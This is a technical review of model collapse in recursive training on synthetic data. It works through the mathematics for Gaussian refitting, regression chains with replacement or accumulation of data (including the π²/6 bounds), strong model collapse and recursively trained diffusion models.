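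The second label is a mistake. When $\Sigma_t$ tends to zero, the first and last parts of the expression vanish and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0$ remains, the full cost of losing all the variety in the data. The average over runs tends to $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0$, because $\Sigma_t$ still averages $\Sigma_0$ even though it vanishes in almost every run. The formula also has an expectation on the left side but none on the right. Written out in one dimension, the two cases are:

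| | Mean term | Spread term | Total $W_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every run | tends to $(\mu_\infty - \mu)^2$ | tends to $\sigma^2$ | finite, different in each run |
| Average over runs | grows as $\sigma^2 t/n$ | tends to $2\sigma^2$ | infinite |

The correction doesn't change their main conclusion that the average distance diverges because the mean wanders, not because the tails vanish. But the lost variance still adds to $W_2$, and in more than half of all runs it ends up contributing more than the mean does.

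### A different divisor removes the divergence

The theorem uses the unbiased variance, which divides by $n - 1$. Maximum likelihood, which is more commonly used to fit generative models, divides by $n$. Shumailov and colleagues note in passing that this would give a biased estimator. The difference changes the theorem, even though it is only 1% of the variance per generation for $n = 100$.

With divisor $n$, the average variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each generation, so the steps of the mean also shrink on average:

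$$\mathbb{E}(\mu_t - \mu)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\left(1 - \frac1n\right)^i = \sigma^2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac1n\right)^t\right].$$

This never exceeds $\sigma^2$. Moreover, what the mean gains in squared error is exactly what the variance loses on average, so the two always add up to $\sigma^2$. Writing $c' = c\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ for the new expected ratio of standard deviations, we get

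$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2(P,Q_t)] = 2\sigma^2(1 - c'^{\,t}) \le 2\sigma^2.$$

Turgeman and Tirer study a set-up in which data accumulate and the expected $W_2^2$ can tend to zero. They prove the same balance there, with the estimated covariance falling short on average by exactly the covariance of the estimated mean.

| $n = 100$ | Divisor $n-1$ | Divisor $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average $W_2^2$, generation 100 | $1.45\sigma^2$ | $1.06\sigma^2$ |
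| Average $W_2^2$, generation 1,000 | $11.8\sigma^2$ | $2.00\sigma^2$ |
| Limit of the average | infinite | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Limit in the median run (large $n$) | $1.67\sigma^2$ | $1.27\sigma^2$ |

Both estimators give $1.5\,\sigma^2 t/n$ to first order, so we cannot tell from the first-order formula whether the average diverges. The choice of divisor also has little effect on a typical run.

The same sensitivity affects the result for models of other shapes. The supplement allows each generation to add an error $\varepsilon_i$ to the sample mean, caused for instance by the training algorithm. If this error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the sample mean, then

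$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2] \ge \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the sample size in generation $i$. The bound requires the covariance to be right on average in every generation. Suppose instead that a procedure loses a share $\delta$ of the variance each time, as one that favours typical outputs would. Without the extra errors, the expected squared error of the mean then stays below $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/(n\delta)$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is a fifth of the original variance. Such a model collapses faster and wanders less.

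### When the mean is known

Xu and colleagues separate the two effects by giving every generation the true mean, so that only the variance needs estimating. The factor $S$ now has $n$ degrees of freedom, and $S^2$ averages $1 + 2/n$. Multiplying $T$ independent factors gives $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_T^4] = \sigma^4(1 + 2/n)^T$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(\sigma_T^2 - \sigma^2)^2 = \left[\left(1 + \frac2n\right)^T - 1\right]\sigma^4.$$

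This error grows exponentially for every sample size, even though the probability that the variance lies below any given positive level tends to 1. Again, the variance shrinks in most runs but becomes very large in a few.

Such an average is hard to observe because it depends on rare, extreme runs. In their simulation of this loop, with $n = 100$ and 10,000 runs, the average squared error after 500 generations was just over 12,000, well below the theorem's value of about 20,000. Even that figure depended on a run with a final variance above 10,000. By our calculation, only about one in 30 experiments of this size would contain such a run, and the rest would give a far smaller average.

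In the same experiment, the average squared Wasserstein distance stays bounded. Since the mean is always correct, $W_2^2$ is $(\sigma_T - \sigma)^2$, whose average never exceeds $2\sigma^2$. Averaged over the same runs, the squared error of the variance grows exponentially, because it involves the fourth power of the standard deviation and so gives far more weight to runs where the standard deviation becomes very large.

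If we instead fix the variance at its true value and estimate only the mean, the steps don't shrink from one generation to the next. The mean's error after $T$ generations is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2T/n$, so a typical run drifts further from the true mean as $T$ grows. With $n = 100$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the median absolute error is $2.1\sigma$. The average and the typical run behave differently only when the variance collapses, so here "arbitrarily far" describes both.

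### Log loss diverges in almost every run

Population risk under log loss gives a third account. The excess risk of $Q_t$ is

$$KL(P\|Q_t) = \log\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu_t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac12.$$

The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is in the denominator and tends to zero, so the excess risk tends to infinity in almost every run, roughly in proportion to $e^{t/n}$. With $n = 100$ and a typical variance, the loss of spread alone adds 0.37 nats of risk at generation 100 and more than 12,000 nats at generation 1,000. Any error in the mean adds to this, and the same error increases the risk more when the model is narrower.

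The strong reading of Theorem 3.1 is therefore correct for log loss. A typical model gets arbitrarily bad at predicting real data because it loses variance. In squared Wasserstein distance, only the average over models diverges, and it does so because of the fitted mean. Someone who calls both quantities "population risk" will correctly conclude that the risk diverges but misidentify the cause.

### How fast must the samples grow?

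A larger sample in each generation makes the steps smaller. Let generation 1 use $n$ real samples, and let $n_t$ be the number of samples drawn from $Q_t$ to fit the next model. With unbiased estimates,

$$\mathbb{E}(\mu_T - \mu)^2 = \sigma^2\left(\frac1n + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}\right).$$

This stays bounded only if the sum of $1/n_t$ converges. Ott proves that the variance collapses exactly when the same sum diverges. The average of $\sigma_T$ also tends to zero in exactly this case, because it is $\sigma$ times a product of factors close to $1 - 1/(4n_t)$.

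If the sample size grows in proportion to $t$, the variance still shrinks towards zero, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ diverges. Shumailov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the sample size must grow faster than linearly, "perhaps quadratically". This is right in the limit, but under linear growth the variance can shrink too slowly to matter in practice. With $n_t = 100t$, the typical variance falls as $T^{-1/100}$, so it takes about $10^{30}$ generations to halve.

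Xu and colleagues work through the case of doubling, $n_t = 2^t n$, when the true variance is 1. The sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$ in units of $1/n$, so the squared error of the mean tends to

$$\frac1n + \frac1n = \frac2n.$$

An infinitely long chain then has only twice the error of the model fitted to real data, and the error vanishes as the original sample grows. No schedule can reduce the error below $1/n$, the error from the real sample. With $n = 100$, however, doubling requires 105 million samples at $t = 20$, while the quadratic schedule $n_t = t^2 n$ requires 40,000 and has a limit of $2.64/n$.

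They also prove a general version for unbiased estimators whose error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Any schedule $n_t = t^{1+s}n$ with $s > 0$ keeps the final estimate close to the truth, with a probability that tends to 1 as $n$ grows. In a simulation, they started with 100 real samples and ran 2,000 generations, estimating the mean of a Gaussian, the rate of an exponential distribution and the scale of a gamma distribution. All three squared errors kept growing with a constant sample size but levelled off with $n_t = 100\,t^{1.1}$. For the Gaussian mean, the formula above gives an error of 20 with the constant sample size and 0.07 with the growing one.

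A biased fitting procedure can require the sample size to grow faster. If each fit adds an error of order $n_t^{-\rho}$ in the same direction, the sum of $n_t^{-\rho}$ must converge as well. For $n_t = t^a n$, this means $a > 1/\rho$. Any $a > 1$ still works if the bias is of order $1/n_t$, but a bias of order $1/\sqrt{n_t}$ requires growth faster than quadratic. If the bias doesn't shrink with the sample size, the sum of the errors diverges under any schedule.

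Another of their simulations compares an unbiased procedure, which averages 100 samples per generation, with a biased one, which averages 200 but adds $1/\sqrt{200}$ to each coordinate. Both have an expected squared error of 0.01 per coordinate after one generation, so a developer who tested only one generation couldn't tell them apart. After 100 generations, by our calculation, the error is 1 for the unbiased procedure and 50.5 for the biased one.

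### Can a later generation beat the first?

Each refit moves the estimated mean by a random step, which sometimes brings it closer to the true mean. Xu and colleagues calculate how often a model trained only on synthetic data ends up closer to the true mean than $Q_1$, the model fitted to real data. They assume that the covariance is known and stays fixed.

In one dimension the argument is short. Let $e$ be the error of the first model and $D$ the total movement since then. The later model is better if $|e + D| < |e|$, which requires $D$ to point against $e$ and to be less than twice as long. The two are independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma^2/n$ and $\sigma^2 v/n$, where $v = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} n/n_t$. Their theorem then reduces to

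$$\Pr(\text{generation } T \text{ is better}) = \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{2}{\sqrt v}.$$

For generation 2, with as many synthetic samples as real ones, $v = 1$ and the chance is 35%. With a constant sample size, it falls to 19% at generation 10 and 6% at generation 100. If the samples double each time, $v$ never exceeds 1 and the chance never falls below 35%. The chance doesn't depend on $n$, because a larger real sample shrinks $e$ and $D$ by the same factor. It also can't exceed one half, however many synthetic samples a developer draws, because $D$ is as likely to point away from the truth as towards it.

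The odds of reducing the error get much worse with more parameters, because the estimate can move in many directions and few of those directions help. For $v = 1$ and $p$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the chance is 28% for $p = 2$, 10% for $p = 8$ and about one in a million for $p = 100$. Xu and colleagues checked their formula by simulating a million ten-generation chains for each schedule, and the curves for 100, 200 and 400 real samples nearly coincided. The formula was also a reasonable approximation for multivariate exponential distributions and for logistic regression, where it became more accurate as the real sample grew.

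With a fixed covariance, $W_2$ is the distance between the means, and the KL divergence increases with it. The two measures therefore rank the generations in the same order, which they rarely do when the covariance can collapse.

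## Does test error keep growing from one generation to the next?

The excess risk of a refitted Gaussian explodes because the model loses its spread. That can't happen in a linear regression loop where the inputs stay real and only the labels (the numbers to predict) come from earlier models, as when a developer collects real questions and has a model answer them. Whether test error keeps growing then depends mostly on what happens to the old data.

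### Labels from the last model

In the set-up of Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, real labels follow $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Generation 1 is a least-squares fit to $n$ real examples. Generation 2 trains on $n$ new inputs, whose labels are the predictions of generation 1 plus fresh noise, and so on. Each model is then scored against the real $w$. (What these papers call test error is the excess risk under squared loss.)

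Suppose there are more examples than the $d$ coefficients. If $X$ holds the inputs and $e$ the fresh noise, least squares recovers the previous model exactly, apart from an error due to the noise:

$$\hat w_t = \hat w_{t-1} + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e_t.$$

The errors of different generations are uncorrelated, so their squares add up. For Gaussian inputs and $n \ge d + 2$, each generation contributes the same amount on average, and the excess risk is

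$$t \times \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}.$$

With $d = 100$, $n = 1{,}101$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first model has an excess risk of 0.1 and the tenth has 1. If the part of $y$ that the inputs explain has variance 10, then from generation 100 onwards the model is no better than always predicting zero.

A typical run drifts about as far as this average says, as with a Gaussian of known variance, because the steps never shrink.

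### More data, same error

Now let the last of $k$ such models label $N$ examples for a final model. Its excess risk is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N - d - 1} + k\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}.$$

With real labels, the error has only the first term, so ten times as much data cuts it about tenfold. With labels from a chain of five models, the error in the example never falls below 0.5, however large $N$ is. Dohmatob and colleagues describe this as a change in the scaling law, the rule for how error falls as the dataset grows.

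Ridge regression adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared size of the coefficients, which mostly suppresses coefficients on inputs that vary little. With real data, the best $\lambda$ gets smaller as the dataset grows, but developers who follow that rule with synthetic labels can make the test error rise. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the final model copy the labellers' mistakes in more directions. One of the paper's set-ups has 300 inputs, with the variance of the $j$th proportional to $1/j^2$, and labellers fitted to 600 examples each. By our calculation, if the largest variance is 1 and $N$ is large, each labeller adds about 0.02 to the error when $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.26 when $\lambda = 0.0001$. The paper says that the error diverges, but for a fixed number of labellers the rise has a ceiling, because each of them adds only about 1 even with no penalty.

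### Fewer examples than coefficients

If $n < d$, the chain can collapse even when the labels contain no noise at all. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest one. This amounts to dropping whatever part of the labeller's coefficients the $n$ inputs don't reveal. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a share $n/d$ of the squared length survives on average. With new inputs in every generation, the chain therefore adds an error of

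$$\left[1 - \left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^t\right]\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

With half as many examples as coefficients, half the signal is gone after one generation and 99.9% after ten. If every generation reuses the same inputs, the loss happens only in the first generation, because later fits keep everything the first one kept. When $n \ge d$, there is no loss, since noiseless labels determine every coefficient.

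This collapse is catastrophic and exponentially fast, as Dohmatob and colleagues say, but the error levels off at $\lVert w\rVert^2$, the error of always predicting zero. The error from noisy labels grows more slowly, at a linear rate, but without bound.

Error may grow faster in real networks than the linear theory predicts. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained two-layer networks in such a loop, the error grew linearly if they kept the first layer fixed, but almost quadratically if they trained both layers.

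### Keeping the old data

Accumulation changes the picture completely, and the simplest case shows why. Estimate the mean of a Gaussian whose variance $\sigma^2$ is known, adding $n$ samples per generation and averaging everything collected so far. Batch $t$ comes from the previous model, so its average is $\mu_{t-1} + e_t$, where $e_t$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The other $t-1$ batches already average $\mu_{t-1}$. Hence

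$$\mu_t = \frac{(t-1)\mu_{t-1} + \mu_{t-1} + e_t}{t} = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}.$$

The new batch agrees with the current estimate except for its noise, and that noise has a weight of only $1/t$. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.645\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The table gives the squared error relative to generation 1. In the third column, the training sets are as large as under accumulation, but all the data come from the latest model, a case Gerstgrasser and colleagues call "halfway". The last column is for a dataset of the same size that contains only real data.

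| Generation | Replacement | Halfway | Accumulation | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 1.645 | 0 |

The error in the halfway column grows only logarithmically, but without limit, so accumulation doesn't work merely by enlarging the training set. It works because old batches keep the estimate from drifting.

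The last column shows a weakness of accumulation. The noise in the real sample, $e_1$, keeps its full weight in every generation, so the expected error never falls below that of the first model. By generation 10, the dataset is ten times as large, but the expected error is 55% higher than the first model's. Ten batches of real data would have reduced it to a tenth of the first model's.

### How general is π²/6?

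Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the bound for the regression loop above. If every generation reuses the same inputs $X$,

$$\hat w_t = w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\left(e_1 + \frac{e_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{e_t}{t}\right),$$

and the excess risk is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ times the same sum of $1/i^2$. In the example with 100 inputs it goes from 0.1 to 0.155 at generation 10 and never passes 0.1645.

The theorem assumes that $n \ge d+2$ and that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. It also takes the noise level as known. Reusing the inputs looks like a convenient simplification, but it isn't what makes the bound hold. With fresh inputs, we calculate that generation $i$ adds

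$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{i\,(in - d - 1)},$$

which is slightly less than before, and the total at generation 10 is 0.152.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* extends the result to exponential families (such as the Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions), generalised linear models such as logistic regression, and most estimators that minimise an average loss. As $n$ grows, the variance of the estimate at generation $t$ tends to $t$ times its first-generation value under replacement and to $\sum_{i=1}^{t} 1/i^2$ times that value under accumulation. The expected KL divergence grows by the same factors, so the bound also applies to the excess risk under log loss. A model late in an accumulating chain is therefore about as accurate as one fitted to 61% ($6/\pi^2$) of the original real data.

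Training on the whole pool takes more compute with each generation, so Dey and Donoho also simulated training each model on only $n$ points picked at random from the pool. After 100 generations, the variance seemed to have levelled off above $\pi^2/6$ times the first generation's, but they couldn't tell whether it was still rising slowly. By our calculation, the ratio converges to $\pi^2/2 - 2 \approx 2.93$.

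The extension's weak point is the order of the limits. The number of generations stays fixed while $n$ goes to infinity, so the share of real data, $1/t$, never goes to zero.

### Repeated maximum likelihood

That gap is where Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, come in. They study accumulation with maximum likelihood, for any family of distributions that meets roughly these conditions:

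- The true parameters lie inside the allowed range, different parameters give different distributions, and all of these distributions cover the same set of possible data.
- Near the truth, the log-likelihood is smooth in the parameters: its second and third derivatives are bounded and its gradient has light tails.
- The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data pin down the parameters, is bounded away from zero in every direction.

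Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the parameters after $T$ generations satisfy

$$\lVert\theta_T - \theta\rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \text{provided } n \ge c\,(\log T + 1)^2\log^2\frac{7dT}{\delta}.$$

The error bound doesn't depend on the number of generations $T$. The required sample size does, but it grows much more slowly than $T$. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, going from ten generations to a million raises it by a factor of 83. So the estimate is consistent (it converges to the truth as $n$ grows) even when almost none of the data are real. The bound also holds for nearly every run, whereas the π²/6 results are about averages. The proof uses the same shrinking steps of weight $1/t$, and also has to show that the curvature of the likelihood stays close to its value at the truth.

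Some condition of this kind is necessary. In the paper's first counterexample, the real data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model family has a parameter $a$ whose true value is 0. Raising $a$ moves a little probability to the region between 2 and 3, part of it into a spike that gets extremely narrow as $a$ increases. The first model fits the real data very well, with $a$ around $1/(2n)$. But by our calculation, the $n$ samples drawn from this model include a point between 2 and 3 in about a fifth of runs. Maximum likelihood then puts the spike on that point, because a narrow enough spike gives it an enormous density, and a spike that narrow requires a large $a$. The second model is far from the truth even though the training set still contains all the real data.

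The family in this example depends on $n$. A second construction gives a single family that works for every $n$, and for that family the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$.

Both constructions break the smoothness condition, since a small change in the parameters produces a very different distribution. They also break the condition that all distributions cover the same data. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a counterexample could satisfy the smoothness condition, and they think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. The assumption about the Fisher information seems the hardest to justify. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), you can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any output. Moving the parameters in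 such directions doesn't change the distribution, so the Fisher information there is zero. A version of the theorem about distributions instead of parameters might avoid this problem, but it would need a different proof.

### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

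There is no chain of generations here. A regression trains once on $n$ examples, of which a share α has real labels. The other labels come from a fixed faulty model with coefficients $w'$. As $n$ grows, least squares settles on a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients, $\alpha w + (1-\alpha)w'$. If $c^2$ is the excess risk of the faulty labeller, the regression's own excess risk tends to $(1-\alpha)^2c^2$. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and $n$ much larger than $d$, their formula gives approximately

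$$\left(\sigma^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)c^2\right)\frac{d}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2c^2.$$

The first term vanishes with more data and the second doesn't.

The 1% claim is true but easy to misread, because the floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. With 1% synthetic labels, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the labeller's excess risk. If $d = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, the floor equals the ordinary sampling error at about a million examples with 1% synthetic labels, and at about 2,900 with 20%.

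Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor but doesn't remove it. If their total weight is $v$, the same averaging argument gives a remaining error of $v^2c^2$, which vanishes only if $v$ goes to zero as the dataset grows. Weighting the examples this way requires knowing which ones are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues imitate networks of different sizes with random projections of the inputs. They find that poor synthetic labels tend to harm larger models more, though this can reverse once the parameters outnumber the examples. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, offer a reason. A larger model can represent more of the difference between the real and the faulty labels, so it learns more of the fault.

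### Why the results are compatible

The π²/6 bound applies to test error as the number of generations goes to infinity with the size of each batch fixed, while the strong model collapse result describes the error as the dataset size goes to infinity with the quality of the labeller fixed.

In a single chain, error can stay bounded across generations without approaching zero as the dataset grows. With accumulation, 100 inputs and 1,101 examples per generation, the excess risk never exceeds 0.1645. It also never falls below 0.1, although the dataset holds 1.1 million examples by generation 1,000, which with real labels would give an error of about 0.00009. This is the kind of plateau, relative to dataset size, that *Strong Model Collapse* describes.

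The floor also doesn't contradict the consistency result of Barzilai and Shamir, because they let $n$ grow in every generation, including the first. More real data then improve the first model and, through it, every later labeller, so $c^2$ shrinks along with $d/n$. In the example, ten times as many examples per generation would lower the ceiling from 0.1645 to 0.015. The floor persists only if the labeller's faults don't shrink as the data grow, for instance because the labeller is too simple or was trained for something else. The chains in the π²/6 theorems and the consistency theorem contain no such fault.

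Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues use this same regression as a case study. Under replacement, the regression collapses if the word means that the risk diverges, but not if it means that the variance vanishes.

### Can the floor be removed?

Li and Zou show that the order of training examples matters in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example. Shuffling real and synthetic examples together produces the usual floor on test error, proportional to the square of the synthetic share. Using the same data in the same proportions, but training on all the synthetic examples first, removes the floor because the synthetic stage only sets the starting point for the real one.

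The real examples correct that starting point more slowly for inputs that vary less. If each example removes 1% of the remaining error in an input's coefficient, 500 examples leave 0.7% of the initial error. For an input with a hundredth of the variance, each example removes 0.01%, and 500 leave 95%. Synthetic pretraining therefore helps exactly when less of its starting error would remain after training on the available real data than would remain from the original starting point.

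Fresh real data are another way out. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study mixing for developers who cannot keep earlier data. For a mean with known variance and equal amounts of real and synthetic data, let $r$ be the weight on the real batch and $V$ the long-run squared error, in units of the error from one real batch. Then

$$V = r^2 + (1-r)^2(V + 1).$$

The best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and it gives $V = 0.618$. Pooling the samples without weights gives $V = 0.667$. With nine synthetic samples per real one, $V$ is 0.526 without weights and 0.282 with the best weight.

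Synthetic data help here because the last model carries information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. Under accumulation, they never helped on average. A developer who could keep those batches would do better still, with an error that reaches 0.1 after ten rounds and continues to fall. The scheme therefore makes sense mainly where old data must be deleted, and He and colleagues mention California's privacy law as a reason for deleting them.

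Synthetic data can also be checked before training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this for linear regression. It discusses an earlier analysis that covers repeated retraining, but only for fixed, orthogonal input directions, which split the regression into separate problems of estimating a single mean.

All of these loops contain a single line of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers many regression models that train on one another's outputs, and counts a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have if trained on real data. If the models are about equally good when trained on real data, whether one of them collapses depends only on its position in the network of who learns from whom. If one is much worse, for example because it had far fewer real examples,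 any model that learns from it is expected to collapse regardless of the network's structure.

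## How far does a generative model drift if some data stay real?

In the regression loops, the inputs stayed real, so a model could only get the labels wrong. A generative model produces the entire data point, so the remaining real data must keep its whole distribution from drifting. Several theorems bound the distance between $P$ and $Q_t$ when some data stay real. The distance falls to zero in some of them and levels off at a positive value in others.

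### A sampler that stops early

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, study mixing for diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. After noising for a time $s$, a data point $X$ becomes

$$X_s = e^{-s/2}X + \sqrt{1-e^{-s}}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. At $s = 0$ the point is intact, and for large $s$ almost nothing of it is left. To generate a new point, the sampler starts from pure noise and works back towards $s = 0$. At each step it needs the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, and a neural network estimates it.

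The score can become enormous as $s$ approaches zero. If all the data sat at a single point, the noisy data would have variance $1 - e^{-s}$, and the typical size of the score would be 10 at $s = 0.01$ and 32 at $s = 0.001$. Samplers therefore usually stop at some small positive time $t_0$. (This $t_0$ is a noise level and has nothing to do with the generation number $t$.)

So even a perfect network with a perfect sampler doesn't reproduce its training distribution. It shrinks every point slightly towards zero and leaves some noise on it. With $t_0 = 0.01$, the shrinkage is 0.5% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the data typically have a standard deviation of about 1. Write $S_{t_0}$ for this smoothing. If a share $\alpha$ of each training set is fresh and real, then

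$$Q_{t+1} = S_{t_0}\big(\alpha P + (1-\alpha)Q_t\big).$$

There is no sampling error in this loop and no learning error. Whatever drift remains comes from stopping early.

### Why the drift stops

When two different models, $Q$ and $Q'$, each go through one round of the loop, their training sets contain the same real share $\alpha$. Moving only the synthetic share, along the optimal transport plan from $Q$ to $Q'$, turns one set into the other. Averaged over the whole set, the squared distance moved is $(1-\alpha)\,W_2^2(Q,Q')$, so mixing multiplies $W_2$ by at most $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$.

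For the smoothing step, add the same noise $Z$ to both points of each pair in the plan. The noise cancels when we subtract one point from the other, and the distance between them shrinks by the factor $e^{-t_0/2}$. One whole round thus multiplies the distance between two models by at most

$$\kappa = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e^{-t_0/2} < 1.$$

A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point (Banach's theorem), so the chain must approach a single limiting distribution $Q_\infty$:

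$$W_2(Q_t, Q_\infty) \le \kappa^t\, W_2(P, Q_\infty).$$

With $t_0 = 0.01$, $\kappa$ is 0.944 if 10% of the data are real and 0.704 if half are. The bound halves every 12 generations in the first case and every two in the second. For $W_1$, the same plan gives a smaller factor, $(1-\alpha)e^{-t_0/2}$, which is 0.896 for $\alpha = 0.1$, because $W_1$ does not square the distances.

### Where the chain ends up

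To find the limit, trace the ancestry of a sample from a late generation. With probability $\alpha$ it descends from a real point in the latest training set, which has gone through one smoothing. With probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ it descends from a real point one generation further back, which has gone through two, and so on. Smoothing $k$ times for $t_0$ is the same as smoothing once for $kt_0$, so

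$$Q_\infty = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^{k-1}S_{kt_0}(P).$$

The average number of smoothings is $1/\alpha$. The limit is close to $P$ if $t_0$ is tiny, and close to a standard Gaussian if $\alpha$ is tiny. It equals $P$ only when $P$ is itself the standard Gaussian. If the limit were $P$, the real and synthetic parts of the mixture would be identical and the loop would reduce to $P = S_{t_0}(P)$, which only the standard Gaussian satisfies.

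The table shows this calculation for $t_0 = 0.01$. The last two rows use $P = N(0,4)$, and the distance is Gelbrich's lower bound. The limit isn't Gaussian, because it mixes Gaussians of different widths.

| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction factor $\kappa$ | 0.944 | 0.704 |
| Average number of smoothings | 10 | 2 |
| Variance of the limit | 3.73 | 3.94 |
| $W_2$ from $P$ to the limit, at least | 0.070 | 0.015 |

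Generation 1 has a variance of 3.97 and is 0.0075 away from $P$, so with 10% real data, compounding makes the distance more than nine times as large. The variance drifts towards 1 rather than 0. If the real variance had been 0.25, the limit would have had a variance of 0.32, and the model's distribution would have become more spread out.

Fine detail suffers more than the variance does. Khelifa and colleagues express the loss through Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussians in which degree 1 captures the mean, degree 2 the variance, and higher degrees finer and finer aspects of shape. The average of the degree-$n$ polynomial over the limit is its average over the real data times

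$$\frac{\alpha e^{-nt_0/2}}{1-(1-\alpha)e^{-nt_0/2}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ this factor is 0.95 at degree 1, 0.91 at degree 2, 0.66 at degree 10 and 0.26 at degree 50.

The effect is more direct when the real data form two narrow clusters, half around −0.2 and half around 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. According to a formula in the paper, the two peaks remain distinct after two smoothings and merge at the third. In the limit, only 19% of the samples come from components that still have two peaks when $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 75% when $\alpha = 0.5$. This difference has little effect on $W_2$, since no point has to move far to restore the gap.

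Log loss also stays bounded in this idealised loop. Smoothing the two parts of the training set separately gives $Q_{t+1} = \alpha Q_1 + (1-\alpha)S_{t_0}(Q_t)$, because $Q_1$ is the smoothed real data. Every later model therefore gives each point at least $\alpha$ times the density that generation 1 gave it, so its population risk exceeds that of generation 1 by at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 2.3 nats for $\alpha = 0.1$. (This is our own derivation. The paper has no bound on log loss.) Under replacement, the refitted Gaussian's log loss went to infinity in almost every run.

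### Adding the learning errors back

Real training adds other errors. The network learns the score imperfectly, the sampler takes a finite number of steps, and it starts from pure noise instead of from very noisy data. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the $W_2$ distance, in any one generation, between what the sampler produces and what the ideal early-stopped sampler would have produced. The triangle inequality gives

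$$W_2(Q_{t+1},Q_\infty) \le \kappa\,W_2(Q_t,Q_\infty) + \delta.$$

Each error enters at full size and then shrinks by $\kappa$ per generation. In the long run they add up to at most

$$\delta(1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\kappa}.$$

The chain ends up inside a ball of this radius around $Q_\infty$. With $t_0 = 0.01$, the radius is about $18\delta$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $3.4\delta$ for $\alpha = 0.5$. A bound on the chain's distance from the real distribution $P$ must also include the distance from $P$ to $Q_\infty$.

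Khelifa and colleagues call early stopping a primary driver of collapse, which seems too strong to us. For $\alpha = 0.1$, even a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives the ball a radius of 0.18, more than twice the lower bound on the distance between $N(0,4)$ and its limit. In their image tests they stop at $t_0 = 0.001$, where that lower bound drops to 0.007. The theorem also takes $\delta$ as given, and they leave its dependence on the number of training examples, the network and the solver for later work.

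The limit also applies only to samplers that leave the last bit of noise in their output. Some samplers finish with a denoising step, which replaces each noisy point with the average of the clean points that could have produced it. These averages vary less than the clean points, so even an exact sampler of this kind would lose a little spread in each generation instead of pulling the variance towards 1.

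### Stopping later in later generations

The floor from early stopping disappears if $t_0$ tends to zero over the generations. Fresh data enter training in every generation, so most of a sample's ancestry is recent, and its accumulated smoothing depends mainly on recent stopping times. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, without learning errors, $Q_t$ converges to $P$ in $W_2$ for any schedule of $t_0$ that tends to zero. If the schedule tends to a positive value, the floor for that value remains.

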